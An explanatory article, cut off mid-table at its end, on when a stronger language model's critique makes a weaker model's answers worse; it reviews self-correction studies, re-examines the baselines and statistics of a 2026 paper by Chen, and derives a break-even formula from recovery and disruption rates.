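# When a stronger model's critique makes a weaker model's answers worse

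## What does it mean for one model to critique another?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its first answer to a hard question is often wrong. One common way to improve the answer is to ask a second model to criticize it, then give the criticism to the first model and have it revise. The method needs no retraining, and it works even with models available only through a company's interface.

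Sometimes, though, the revised answers score lower than the first model's answers without help, even when the second model is the better of the two. One proposed explanation is that the criticism pushes the first model away from the kind of text and reasoning on which it performs well. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this supervision-induced distribution shift. There are also simpler possible explanations. The criticism may have been false, the first model may have accepted it too readily, or the comparison may have been unfair.

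### A right answer, "corrected"

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a transcript in which the procedure goes wrong on a school math problem. Terry eats two yogurts a day, a pack of four costs 5 dollars, and the problem asks how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly answered 75 dollars, reasoning that Terry eats half a pack a day and that half a pack costs 2.50 dollars.

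The researchers then told the model to review its answer and find problems with it. The critique restated that a pack lasts two days and that yogurt costs 2.50 dollars a day. But the model then multiplied 2.50 by 15, the number of packs, instead of by 30, the number of days, and got 37.50 dollars. When the researchers asked for an improved answer, the model apologized and repeated the 37.50. Multiplying the 15 packs by 5 dollars each would have exposed the error, since it gives 75 dollars again.

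GPT-3.5 wrote both the answer and the critique here, but the steps are the same when a different model writes the critique. The *actor* is the model that writes the answer and later revises it. The *critic*, which some papers call the "supervisor", is the model that reads the answer and writes feedback. A *round* is one critique followed by one revision, and the yogurt problem went through one round. The actor's *standalone score* is its accuracy on the same tasks without a critic, and critiques help only if they raise accuracy above that score.

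Two more terms describe how the actor and critic relate. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of data and training, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters). Google's Gemma models are a different family. *Headroom* is the critic's standalone accuracy minus the actor's, in percentage points. If the critic scores 80% and the actor scores 70%, the headroom is 10 points. Because headroom compares averages, the critic working alone could still be wrong on up to 20% of the tasks in this example while the actor is right on them.

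### What the critique changes

Write x for the problem and y for a complete answer, reasoning included. A language model does not store one answer to x. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where the subscripts on this one line number the tokens. From here on they number the attempts. The actor's first answer is a draw from the distribution π(y | x); call it y₀. The critic reads x and y₀ and writes a critique, c. The actor's revision is then a draw from

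π(y | x, y₀, c).

Both expressions use the same π because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same. The expressions differ only in the text to the right of the bar.

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, define the roles in much this way. They also distinguish a revision that follows a critique from one drawn from π(y | x, y₀), where the actor sees the question and its first answer, but no critique. This distinction is useful because a score can fall simply because the actor revises its answer, whatever the critic wrote. When there are several rounds, Xi and colleagues feed back all the earlier answers and critiques, while Chen feeds back only the latest of each. The loop ends when the critic finds nothing left to fix or after a set number of rounds.

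When the actor conditions on a critique, the critique becomes part of the text it is continuing. Nothing in this step checks whether the critique is true. The actor computes new probabilities for every possible continuation, and those that fit a conversation in which someone has just pointed out a mistake tend to become more likely relative to the rest. Suppose the actor gave "75 dollars" a probability of 0.8 before the critique and gives it 0.3 afterwards (invented numbers). The actor's weights are the same as before, but they now favour a different answer because the context has changed.

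This also lets us define "better" and "worse" exactly. The standalone score is the probability that π(y | x) assigns to right answers, averaged over the tasks. The score after one round of critique is the same average for π(y | x, y₀, c), taken also over the actor's possible first answers y₀ and the critic's possible critiques c of them. Critique helps if the second score is higher, which happens when more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

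Huang and colleagues proposed a version of the distribution-shift idea in 2023. They argued that if a model is well trained and its prompt is well designed, its first answer should be about the best it can produce for that prompt. Feedback adds to the prompt, which they said may skew the result. They offered this as an intuition to explain their results and ran no experiment to isolate it.

### Shift in training and shift in use

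"Distribution shift" is an older term, and much of the work that uses it concerns training. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, describe the standard case, in which a small student model learns by imitating a stronger teacher's text. During training, the student only continues from text the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it makes an early mistake that the teacher would not have made. It then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which leads to further mistakes.

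In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found a related problem when a model revises its own answers. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash make two attempts at each of many competition mathematics problems, and used the results to build a fixed set of examples in which the second attempt corrects the first. As they trained the model on these examples, it got better at correcting first attempts written by its original version, but worse at correcting the ones it now wrote itself. To address this, they trained the model on its own fresh attempts.

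A critique loop changes the actor's context without training either model. Supervision-induced distribution shift here means a change in the actor's output distribution caused by conditioning on a critic's feedback. The shift is harmful when it moves probability away from right answers. The link with the training results is a conjecture. A critique from another model may be *off-distribution text*, meaning text the actor would have been unlikely to write, and the actor's training may have prepared it badly to continue from such text. The experiments on training make this plausible but do not establish it, and models cope well enough with users' questions, which are also text they did not write.

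A shift in the actor's distribution is not bad in itself. A critique that caused no shift would be useless, because the revised answers would be right just as often as before. Some very large shifts are almost wholly good. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) graded answers to 1,000 problems against checklists and then told each model which items its answer had missed. By the fifth attempt, Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, reached 98.4%, a rise of 79.7 points. This feedback came straight from the grading checklist, so it was about as reliable as feedback can be, and more reliable than feedback from a critic that has to find the faults itself.

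Added context can make a model's answers better or worse. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models answered a question, saw what other models had supposedly answered, and could then change their answers. They abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers disagreed among themselves and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimously right peers raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. The gap between the two effects is partly due to difficulty, since a question that a model missed at first is likely to be harder. The peers also gave only answers, without critiques. Still, to tell whether a critique did damage, one has to know which answers it made more likely, not just that it changed the actor's distribution.

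### The first results, and why a stronger critic looked like the cure

The loop became popular in March 2023 with two papers. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and making code more readable. On mathematics the gain was only 0 to 0.2 points, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain grew to more than 5 points.

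In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a signal of success or failure was turned into a written reflection, which the model kept in its context for the next attempt. The paper reported gains of 22 points on simulated household tasks, 20 on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and 11 on a programming test. In the Wikipedia experiment, an automatic comparison with the known answers identified the questions the model had failed, and the model retried only those. Because it never retried a question it had answered correctly, its score could hardly go down.

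Huang and colleagues first used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, as earlier work had done, and then removed that protection by running the loop without the key. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, answer key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no answer key |
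|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The drop to 41.8% probably overstates the problem, because the instruction to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA tend to look half-plausible. GPT-4-Turbo still lost accuracy on GSM8K with three more neutral instructions, but only 0.5 to 3.5 points. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself before any special training. Its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it fixed its answers to 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

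Newer models are better at correcting their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five, and revision without outside help raised the pooled score on every benchmark. The largest gains came on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. On a harder set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, one model did so on 13.25%. In programming, where error messages supply outside information, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports gains for all seven models tested. Lee and colleagues found weaker results on open-ended work. With no hint about what was missing, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five attempts and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. The 2023 result therefore no longer holds as a general rule,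 though it still applies to some extent where a model cannot easily check its own answer.

This weakness in checking made an outside critic attractive. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) splits self-correction into finding the mistake and fixing it. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly named the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning 52.9% of the time. When the researchers told models where the mistake was, the models fixed many wrong answers and did little damage to right ones. If models struggle mainly with finding mistakes, the obvious remedy is to give that job to a model that is better at it.

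In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) replaced weaker models' feedback on their own programs with feedback from stronger models. They gave Code Llama feedback from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and gave GPT-3.5 feedback from GPT-4. In every case, this worked better than both the weaker model's own feedback and simply sampling more programs from it. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with explanations from human programmers. The human feedback was plainly inaccurate in 7 of 80 cases, compared with 32 of 80 for GPT-4's.

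Results like these support Huang and colleagues' advice to use valid outside feedback where it exists, and Chen later argued that an external and usually stronger critic gets around the limits of self-correction. But the evidence came from experiments that supplied information a critic ordinarily lacks. In Olausson and colleagues' experiments, a program reached the critic only after failing a test, so the critic could never lead the actor to change a right answer. Tyen and colleagues supplied error locations that were known to be true. In ordinary use, a critic receives both right and wrong answers and has to work out for itself which are which.

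## What did the study that named the problem find?

In April 2026, Chen tested the ordinary case, in which critics have no answer key. Chen set out to show that critique helps, and most of the paper is about a critique method called Verbal Process Supervision. The losses appear in the same results tables as some very large gains.

### How the loop works

The actor writes a solution in steps. The critic reads the problem and the whole solution, then labels each step correct, partially correct or incorrect. It describes the issue with each partially correct step and gives a specific correction for each incorrect one. If all the steps and the final answer are right, the critic writes CONVERGED and the loop stops. Otherwise the actor writes a new solution, keeping the steps marked correct. Chen let the loop run for up to four rounds and left a better stopping rule, based on predicted headroom,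 to future work.

The labels work as instructions, so if the critic marks a sound step as incorrect, the actor is instructed to replace it with a supposed correction.

Chen uses a counting problem to illustrate the value of labelling steps. The actor had chosen the right strategy but counted one boundary case twice in step 5. A vague critique called the answer wrong and suggested a different way of counting, and the actor then dropped its strategy and made a new mistake. When the critic instead approved steps 1 to 4 and asked the actor to subtract 1 in step 5, the actor got the right answer.

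The vague critique came from Chen's version of Reflexion, in which the critic sees only the final answer and writes two or three sentences that mention no particular step. Chen also compared the method with a vote, in which the actor answers five times without a critic and the most common answer is used. Chen describes the comparisons in the abstract as compute-matched, but according to the appendix, four rounds used 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute as the vote. Both comparisons have results only for pairs in which an OpenAI GPT-5.4 model criticised itself.

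### Gains and losses

Chen used three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. AIME 2025 is an American high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems, each with a whole-number answer. LiveCodeBench V6 has competitive programming problems, and a program counts as correct only if it passes a set of tests.

Two of the actors, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, are models whose weights anyone can download. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 criticised Nemotron's answers, while Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B each criticised those of GPT-OSS 20B. In the remaining pairs, a GPT-5.4 model was both critic and actor. Its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it reasons before answering, was high as the critic and low as the actor. The table gives percentage accuracy, and "best with critique" is the highest score from any of the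 four rounds.

| Test | Critic | Actor | Critic alone | Actor alone | Best with critique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, high effort | GPT-5.4, low effort | 92.8 | 92.8 | 94.9 | +2.1 |
| GPQA | GLM-5.1 | Nemotron-3-Super | 86.2 | 79.2 | 61.1 | −18.1 |
| GPQA | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B | 84.3 | 71.5 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | 80.1 | 71.5 | 72.2 | +0.7 |
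| AIME | GPT-5.4 nano, high effort | GPT-5.4 nano, low effort | 26.7 | 26.7 | 90.0 | +63.3 |
| AIME | GLM-5.1 | Nemotron-3-Super | 92.7 | 90.2 | 80.0 | −10.2 |
| AIME | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B | 89.2 | 11.7 | 70.0 | +58.3 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | 78.3 | 11.7 | 63.3 | +51.6 |
| Code | GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | not given | not given | 50.0 | unknown |
| Code | GLM-5.1 | Nemotron-3-Super | 77.8 | 78.9 | 15.4 | −63.5 |
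| Code | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B | 80.0 | 70.0 | 36.3 | −33.7 |
| Code | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | 60.0 | 70.0 | 41.2 | −28.8 |

On AIME, critique seems to raise GPT-OSS 20B from a very poor score to a good one. With critique, Nemotron scores lower on all three tests, and its code score collapses. If the figures are right, at least four in five of the coding problems that Nemotron would have solved alone ended with a failing program.

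Chen ran each configuration once. On AIME one problem is worth 3.3 points, so Nemotron's loss there is about three problems and could be bad luck. Its loss on GPQA is about 36 questions, which is far too many for luck. Chen concedes that the 2.1-point gain for GPT-5.4 is within the noise. In the abstract, Chen presents that pair's 94.9% as passing a state of the art of 94.1%. But OpenAI had already listed 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro at its launch in March, in a table that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use*. The pair's lead over that score is one question.

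The "best" column also makes critique look more effective, because the best round was chosen after the scores were known. After the fourth round, Nemotron was at 70.0% on AIME, and GPT-OSS 20B with Gemma as its critic was at 67.7% on GPQA, below its listed standalone score. In the paper's summary, Chen counts five gains and six losses, but the table has six gains and five losses. Chen may have used the round-four scores for every pair, which would give the summary's count, though Chen's own list of failures contains only five.

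### Chen's explanations for the losses

Chen explains the losses differently on each test. On GPQA, GLM-5.1 scores 7 points higher than Nemotron when each works alone, so headroom does not predict a large drop. Chen attributes the drop to a mismatch between the models, citing Nemotron's reasoning style and its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Chen suggests that format compatibility between critic and actor matters separately from headroom.

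This is the only result that Chen labels a cross-family shift, so the paper's evidence for the idea comes from one critic and one actor on one test. Chen does not report measuring how the critiques changed Nemotron's probabilities, and "mismatch" here is mostly a name for whatever headroom doesn't explain. Gemma and GPT-OSS also come from different families, and that pair gained slightly on GPQA. Nemotron was never paired with a critic from its own family. The loss could therefore come from the difference in family, from something peculiar to either model, or from the software that connected them.

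On AIME, Chen points to the actor's low headroom. This is a good but partial explanation. An actor with 27 right answers out of 30 can gain at most three and lose up to 27, so even a critic that fixes all three errors does net harm if it spoils four right answers. This can happen without a distribution shift.

Chen argues that the decisive errors in code show only when the program runs, such as an integer that grows too large for its allotted space or a loop that goes one step too far on an unusual input. A critic that cannot run the program will tend to miss these errors, and Chen proposes adding test results to the critique. Missed errors would explain why critique brings no gain, but they would not explain the fall from 78.9% to 15.4%, because a critic that only misses errors leaves working programs unchanged. Something must have broken those programs. Verbal feedback on code also helped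 in Olausson and colleagues' experiments, where every program had already failed a test.

### Where the standalone scores probably came from

Each change in the table is calculated by subtracting the standalone score, so it is only as reliable as that score. Chen describes the main-text numbers as single-run estimates. A single run on 30 problems can only give a multiple of 1/30, but two of the standalone AIME scores are not multiples. A score of 90.2% would mean 27.06 problems solved, and 11.7% would mean 3.5. In the statistical notes, Chen credits critique with 17.5 additional correct answers. However, all 16 AIME scores with critique (four pairs over four rounds) correspond to whole numbers of problems.

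The same split appears on GPQA. None of the three actor baselines corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, but 15 of the 16 scores with critique do.

Most of the standalone scores match figures the models' developers published. Nemotron's GPQA and AIME scores match those on NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b* page, and its code score is close to the one in the technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The GPQA scores of both GPT-OSS models are in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). All three of Gemma's scores are on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, and GLM-5.1's GPQA score is on its model page, *GLM 5.1*.

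Some of the scores match results on the wrong test. Gemma's 89.2% is its score on AIME 2026, not AIME 2025. The AIME and code scores that Chen lists for GLM-5.1 appear in the technical report for its predecessor, *GLM-5* (2026), as results on AIME 2026 and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software projects.

| Model | Test, as Chen lists it | Chen's standalone score | Published score |
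|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | GPQA | 79.2 | 79.23 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | AIME 2025 | 90.2 | 90.21 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | LiveCodeBench V6 | 78.9 | 78.69 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPQA | 71.5 | 71.5 at high effort |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AIME 2025 | 11.7 | 37.1, 72.1 and 91.7 at low, medium and high effort |
| GPT-OSS 20B | LiveCodeBench V6 | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA | 80.1 | 80.1 at high effort |
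| GPT-OSS 120B | AIME 2025 | 78.3 | 50.4, 80.0 and 92.5 at low, medium and high effort |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | AIME 2025 | 89.2 | 89.2, on AIME 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | LiveCodeBench V6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | GPQA | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 92.7, for GLM-5 on AIME 2026 |
| GLM-5.1 | LiveCodeBench V6 | 77.8 | 77.8, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified |

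The simplest explanation for the matching numbers is that Chen ran the critique loops but took most of the standalone scores from published pages. This is an inference, but it would also explain why scores work out to fractions of a problem, since developers usually average several runs. NVIDIA, for instance, averaged eight runs on GPQA and three on LiveCodeBench for a later model in the same series, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

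If the inference is right, each change in the results table mixes the effect of the critic with every other difference between the developer's test and Chen's. These differences can be large. OpenAI reports that GPT-OSS 20B writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average, so a tighter length limit would cut many of its solutions short. The company also calls it critical to use the models' own chat format, and advises developers to remove the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. A critique loop that returned this reasoning to the actor would go against that advice. A matched baseline, with the actor working alone under the same prompts and limits, would have removed these differences from the comparison.

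### The largest gains may not be gains

For GPT-OSS 20B on AIME, whether critique helped can depend entirely on the effort setting used for comparison. The model's best scores with critique were 70.0% and 63.3%. These are 32.9 and 26.2 points above OpenAI's low-effort score of 37.1%, but 2.1 and 8.8 points below the medium-effort score of 72.1%, and 21.7 and 28.4 points below the high-effort score of 91.7%.

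Chen's 11.7% matches none of the three. It differs from 91.7% by one digit, and Chen's GPQA baseline for the same model is the high-effort score, so a copying error is possible. It could also be the average of two runs with three and four right answers, which might happen if a tight length limit cut off most solutions. Either way, the rise from 11.7% to 70.0% is poor evidence that critique greatly improved a weak model's answers.

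The figure of 26.7% for GPT-5.4 nano has a different problem. Suppose the actor really had a 26.7% chance of solving each problem. The chance that at least one of five answers is right would be

1 − (1 − 0.267)⁵ ≈ 0.79.

If an actor is right 26.7% of the time, even a perfect judge, who always picked a right answer when there was one, could expect to score no more than about 79% when choosing among five of its answers, and less if some problems are harder than others. A vote cannot do better than a perfect judge, yet Chen's vote over five answers, supposedly from this same actor, scored 88.9%. The actor in the vote was almost certainly much better than the one that scored 26.7%.

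The lower figure had appeared a month earlier in Meany's *GPT-5.4 Benchmark Review* (2026), which reported that nano scored 26.67% on AIME 2025 in tests by the evaluation company LayerLens. The full GPT-5.4 scored only 16.67% in the same tests. A more likely explanation than Meany's, that smaller models are sometimes better, is that the models ran with little or no reasoning. A low score on AIME 2026 also suggests this. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026) reports 40% for GPT-5.4 nano and 76.7% for the older GPT-5 nano, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes the newer model as a significant upgrade.

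Critique added 1.1 points when measured against the vote instead of the 26.7% baseline. Chen claims only that critique matched the vote on AIME. The appendix equates the 1.1 points with one extra correct answer, but one answer out of 30 is worth 3.3 points.

An unmatched baseline can also make a gain look smaller. Chen lists GPT-5.4 at 92.8% on GPQA at both high and low effort, and The Decoder shows the same 92.8% in OpenAI's launch table. Effort usually affects scores on this test; GPT-OSS 20B, for example, scores 56.8% at low effort and 71.5% at high effort. In Chen's vote, the low-effort GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%, and a single answer would probably have done no better. Critique may therefore have added about 5 points for this pair, rather than the 2.1 points measured from the 92.8% baseline.

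### Headroom as a predictor

Chen's main statistical claim is that headroom predicts how much critique helps, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 means a perfect straight-line relationship). Chen divides the results into three regimes. Headroom above 50 points brings a gain above 50, headroom between 0 and 13 brings a gain of up to 5, and negative headroom brings a loss in all three cases where it occurs.

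The table supports this only in part. Seven pairs have headroom between 0 and 13 points. Three gained up to 5 points, three lost between 10.2 and 33.7, and GPT-5.4 nano gained 63.3 with no headroom. Only two pairs, not three, have negative headroom. One of the two depends on a score that puts GPT-OSS 120B ten points below the smaller GPT-OSS model at programming, which is hard to believe. NVIDIA lists the larger model at 88.0% on what it labels version 5 of the same test.

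The correlation across all eleven pairs in the table is about 0.64. It rises to 0.90 without the two pairs in which a GPT-5.4 model criticised itself, so Chen probably calculated the correlation from the other nine. Self-criticism may deserve separate treatment, but leaving it out removes the largest exception to the rule.

The remaining evidence depends heavily on GPT-OSS 20B's two AIME results. The correlation over the other seven pairs is about 0.51. Both AIME results also use the 11.7% standalone score, and an error in that score would create a correlation by itself. Headroom and gain are both calculated by subtracting the actor's standalone score, so a score that is 80 points too low adds 80 points to each. Replacing 11.7% with OpenAI's high-effort score of 91.7% is enough to cut the correlation over all nine pairs from 0.90 to about 0.44. These numbers do not establish the underlying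 idea, though it may still be right, since a critic that knows more than the actor has more to offer.

### The losses have the same weakness

Nemotron's baselines look sounder than the 11.7% figure, because NVIDIA's figures are for the right model and the right tests. But Chen's tables don't include a score for Nemotron without a critic in Chen's own set-up. After one round of critique, Nemotron scored 56.6% on GPQA, well below NVIDIA's 79.23%. The critiques may have caused this gap, but so may a length limit, a badly formatted prompt, or software that failed to find the final answer in the revised text.

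The code results give some reason to suspect the set-up. GPT-5.4 mini scored only 41.7% on code in the five-answer vote, which had no critic. That is about 19 points below the 61.0% that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA report, gives for GPT-OSS 20B working alone. Yet GPT-5.4 mini is the stronger model on GPQA, with 88.0% to GPT-OSS 20B's 71.5% when each runs at its top effort setting. Low effort may explain part of the gap on code. But because a capable model scored so low without a critic, critique is probably not the only thing lowering the other code scores.

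The code scores with critique may also come from a different set of problems than the standalone scores. Eleven of the twelve code scores for the open models with critique correspond to a whole number of problems out of 182, which suggests that Chen ran the loop on 182 problems. None of the standalone code scores does. Judging by *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's usual set for this version of the test has 454 problems.

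Chen planned to add averages over repeated runs to the paper's final version. Neither that version nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Running Nemotron alone on the 198 GPQA questions, with Chen's prompts and limits, would show how much of the 18-point loss is real.

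## When does critique lower the score?

A change in accuracy, such as Nemotron's drop from 79.2% alone to 61.1% with critique, shows only the critic's net effect, not how many answers it corrected and how many it made wrong. Both counts depend partly on how often the actor was right before the critique, so the same critic can raise a weak actor's score and lower a strong one's.

### Four possible outcomes

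An actor that attempts the same task with and without help can succeed both times, fail both times, succeed only with help, or succeed only without it. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts these outcomes for 85,392 pairs of runs, using four models and seven benchmarks. In each pair, the model used a standard interface for one run, and for the other it also saw its execution errors and could retry up to three times. Software supplied this feedback rather than a critic model, but the outcomes of critique can be counted the same way.

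| | Right with feedback | Wrong with feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without feedback | 37,568 | 2,340 | 39,908 |
| Wrong without feedback | 3,886 | 41,598 | 45,484 |

The *recovery rate*, r, is the share of wrong answers that end up right, here 3,886 out of 45,484, or 8.5%. The *disruption rate*, d, is the share of right answers that end up wrong, here 2,340 out of 39,908, or 5.9%. Most of these 6,226 changes cancelled out, so accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, from 46.7% to 48.5%.

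Let p be the actor's failure rate without help. Wrong answers make up a share p of the tasks, and a fraction r of them become right, which adds p × r to the score. Right answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and a fraction d of them become wrong, which subtracts (1 − p) × d. So

change in accuracy = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

For the table above, this gives 0.533 × 0.085 − 0.467 × 0.059 ≈ 0.018, the 1.8 points. Setting the change to zero and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

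p* = d / (r + d).

The critic lowers the actor's score when the actor fails less often than the break-even failure rate, p*, and raises it when the actor fails more often. Here p* is about 41%, and the models failed 53% of the time, so their scores rose.

This formula is an identity, so it holds whenever p, r and d come from the same runs, whether the right answers were lost to false criticism, a distribution shift or a length limit. It becomes a prediction only when someone measures r and d on one set of tasks and applies them to another.

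Chance can inflate both rates when they come from separate runs. Suppose an actor has a 50% chance of solving each task and the critic has no effect. Two independent runs will disagree on about half the tasks, so r and d will both be near 50%. The net change will be about zero, but it would be wrong to blame the critic for every answer that went from right to wrong.

### Why good actors have the most to lose

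When an actor is nearly always right, as Nemotron is on AIME, there are few wrong answers for critique to fix and many right ones it could spoil. For critique to help, r/d must exceed (1 − p) / p, which grows quickly as the actor improves.

| Actor's accuracy alone | r must be more than | Highest harmless d if the critic repairs half the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × d | 50% |
| 70% | 2.3 × d | 21% |
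| 80% | 4 × d | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 × d | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 × d | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 × d | 0.5% |

Suppose a critic repairs 12% of wrong answers and spoils 56% of right ones. The break-even failure rate is 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. An actor that fails 89% of its tasks gains 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. An actor that fails 21% of them loses about 42 points, although the repair and spoil rates are unchanged.

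We can also use the formula to work backwards from a drop in score. Nemotron apparently fell 18.1 points from 79.2%. If the critic repaired none of Nemotron's wrong answers, it must have spoiled 23% of the right ones. If it repaired half of the wrong ones, it must have spoiled 36%. We can't tell from the two scores alone which of these happened, or whether the critic repaired some other share.

Real models show the same effect. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for models that revise their own answers. The researchers asked each model a question and then asked it again. On GSM8K, the school math test, GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers, while Llama3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, spoiled 8.3%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, and Llama's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Llama gained partly because it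 repaired a larger share of its wrong answers, 44.9% against 23.9%, and partly because it had more wrong answers to repair. If GPT-4 Turbo had started with Llama's failure rate of 29% and kept its own r and d, it would have gained almost 5 points.

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, arrived at the same formula in robotics. Their controller checks for signs that a robot arm is about to fail, retraces the arm's recent motion and lets it try again. On one set of tasks, a robot model called π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would outweigh repairing every failure. Across four sets of tasks, a weaker model, SmolVLA, gained 7.4 points where it had succeeded 61% of the time, 5.1 where it had succeeded 85%, and 1.3 where it had succeeded 93%, but lost 0.2 where it had succeeded 95%.

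The tasks themselves may partly explain that ordering, because r and d also change from one set to another. Jin and colleagues found that the recovery rate depends heavily on whether a failure leaves a visible error. On SQuAD, a reading test, Qwen3.5-9B recovered from 76.9% of failures that left an error signal and 1.3% of those that did not. Nearly all of these recoveries fixed the format of the answer. If a strong actor's remaining failures mostly leave no visible error, r will fall as the actor improves, and the break-even point will rise.

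The wording of the request also affects the score. Yang and colleagues compared their plain repeated question with a prompt that told Llama3-8B to look for errors. Averaged over three tests, the recovery rate rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the disruption rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. The plain prompt raised the score on all three tests, but by the formula, the error-seeking prompt would lower it by 2 to 8 points on each.

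### An accurate critic that made agents worse

A critic that is good at recognizing failure might avoid disruption by leaving successful runs alone. Vasudev and colleagues tested this in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (February 2026). They trained a small critic to read the work of an agent (a model that works in steps and can use tools) and predict whether the agent would fail.

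On recorded runs, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the researchers intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's latest action and made it try again. "Append" added a warning that the action might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider. They tested each method with the critic's original risk scores and with scores rescaled to be less overconfident.

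Each of the three agents tested was built on a different language model. HotPotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA sets research tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. The table gives the success rate of each agent working alone (in percent), then the range of changes across the versions tested (in percentage points).

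| Agent | HotPotQA alone | Change | GAIA alone | Change | ALFWorld alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | −2.3 to −7.3 | 18.9 | −4.4 to −10.0 | 5.8 | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 0 to −3.7 | 34.4 | −3.3 to −11.1 | 14.7 | +0.3 to +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | −26.0 to −29.3 | 46.7 | −30.0 to −34.4 | not given | not given |

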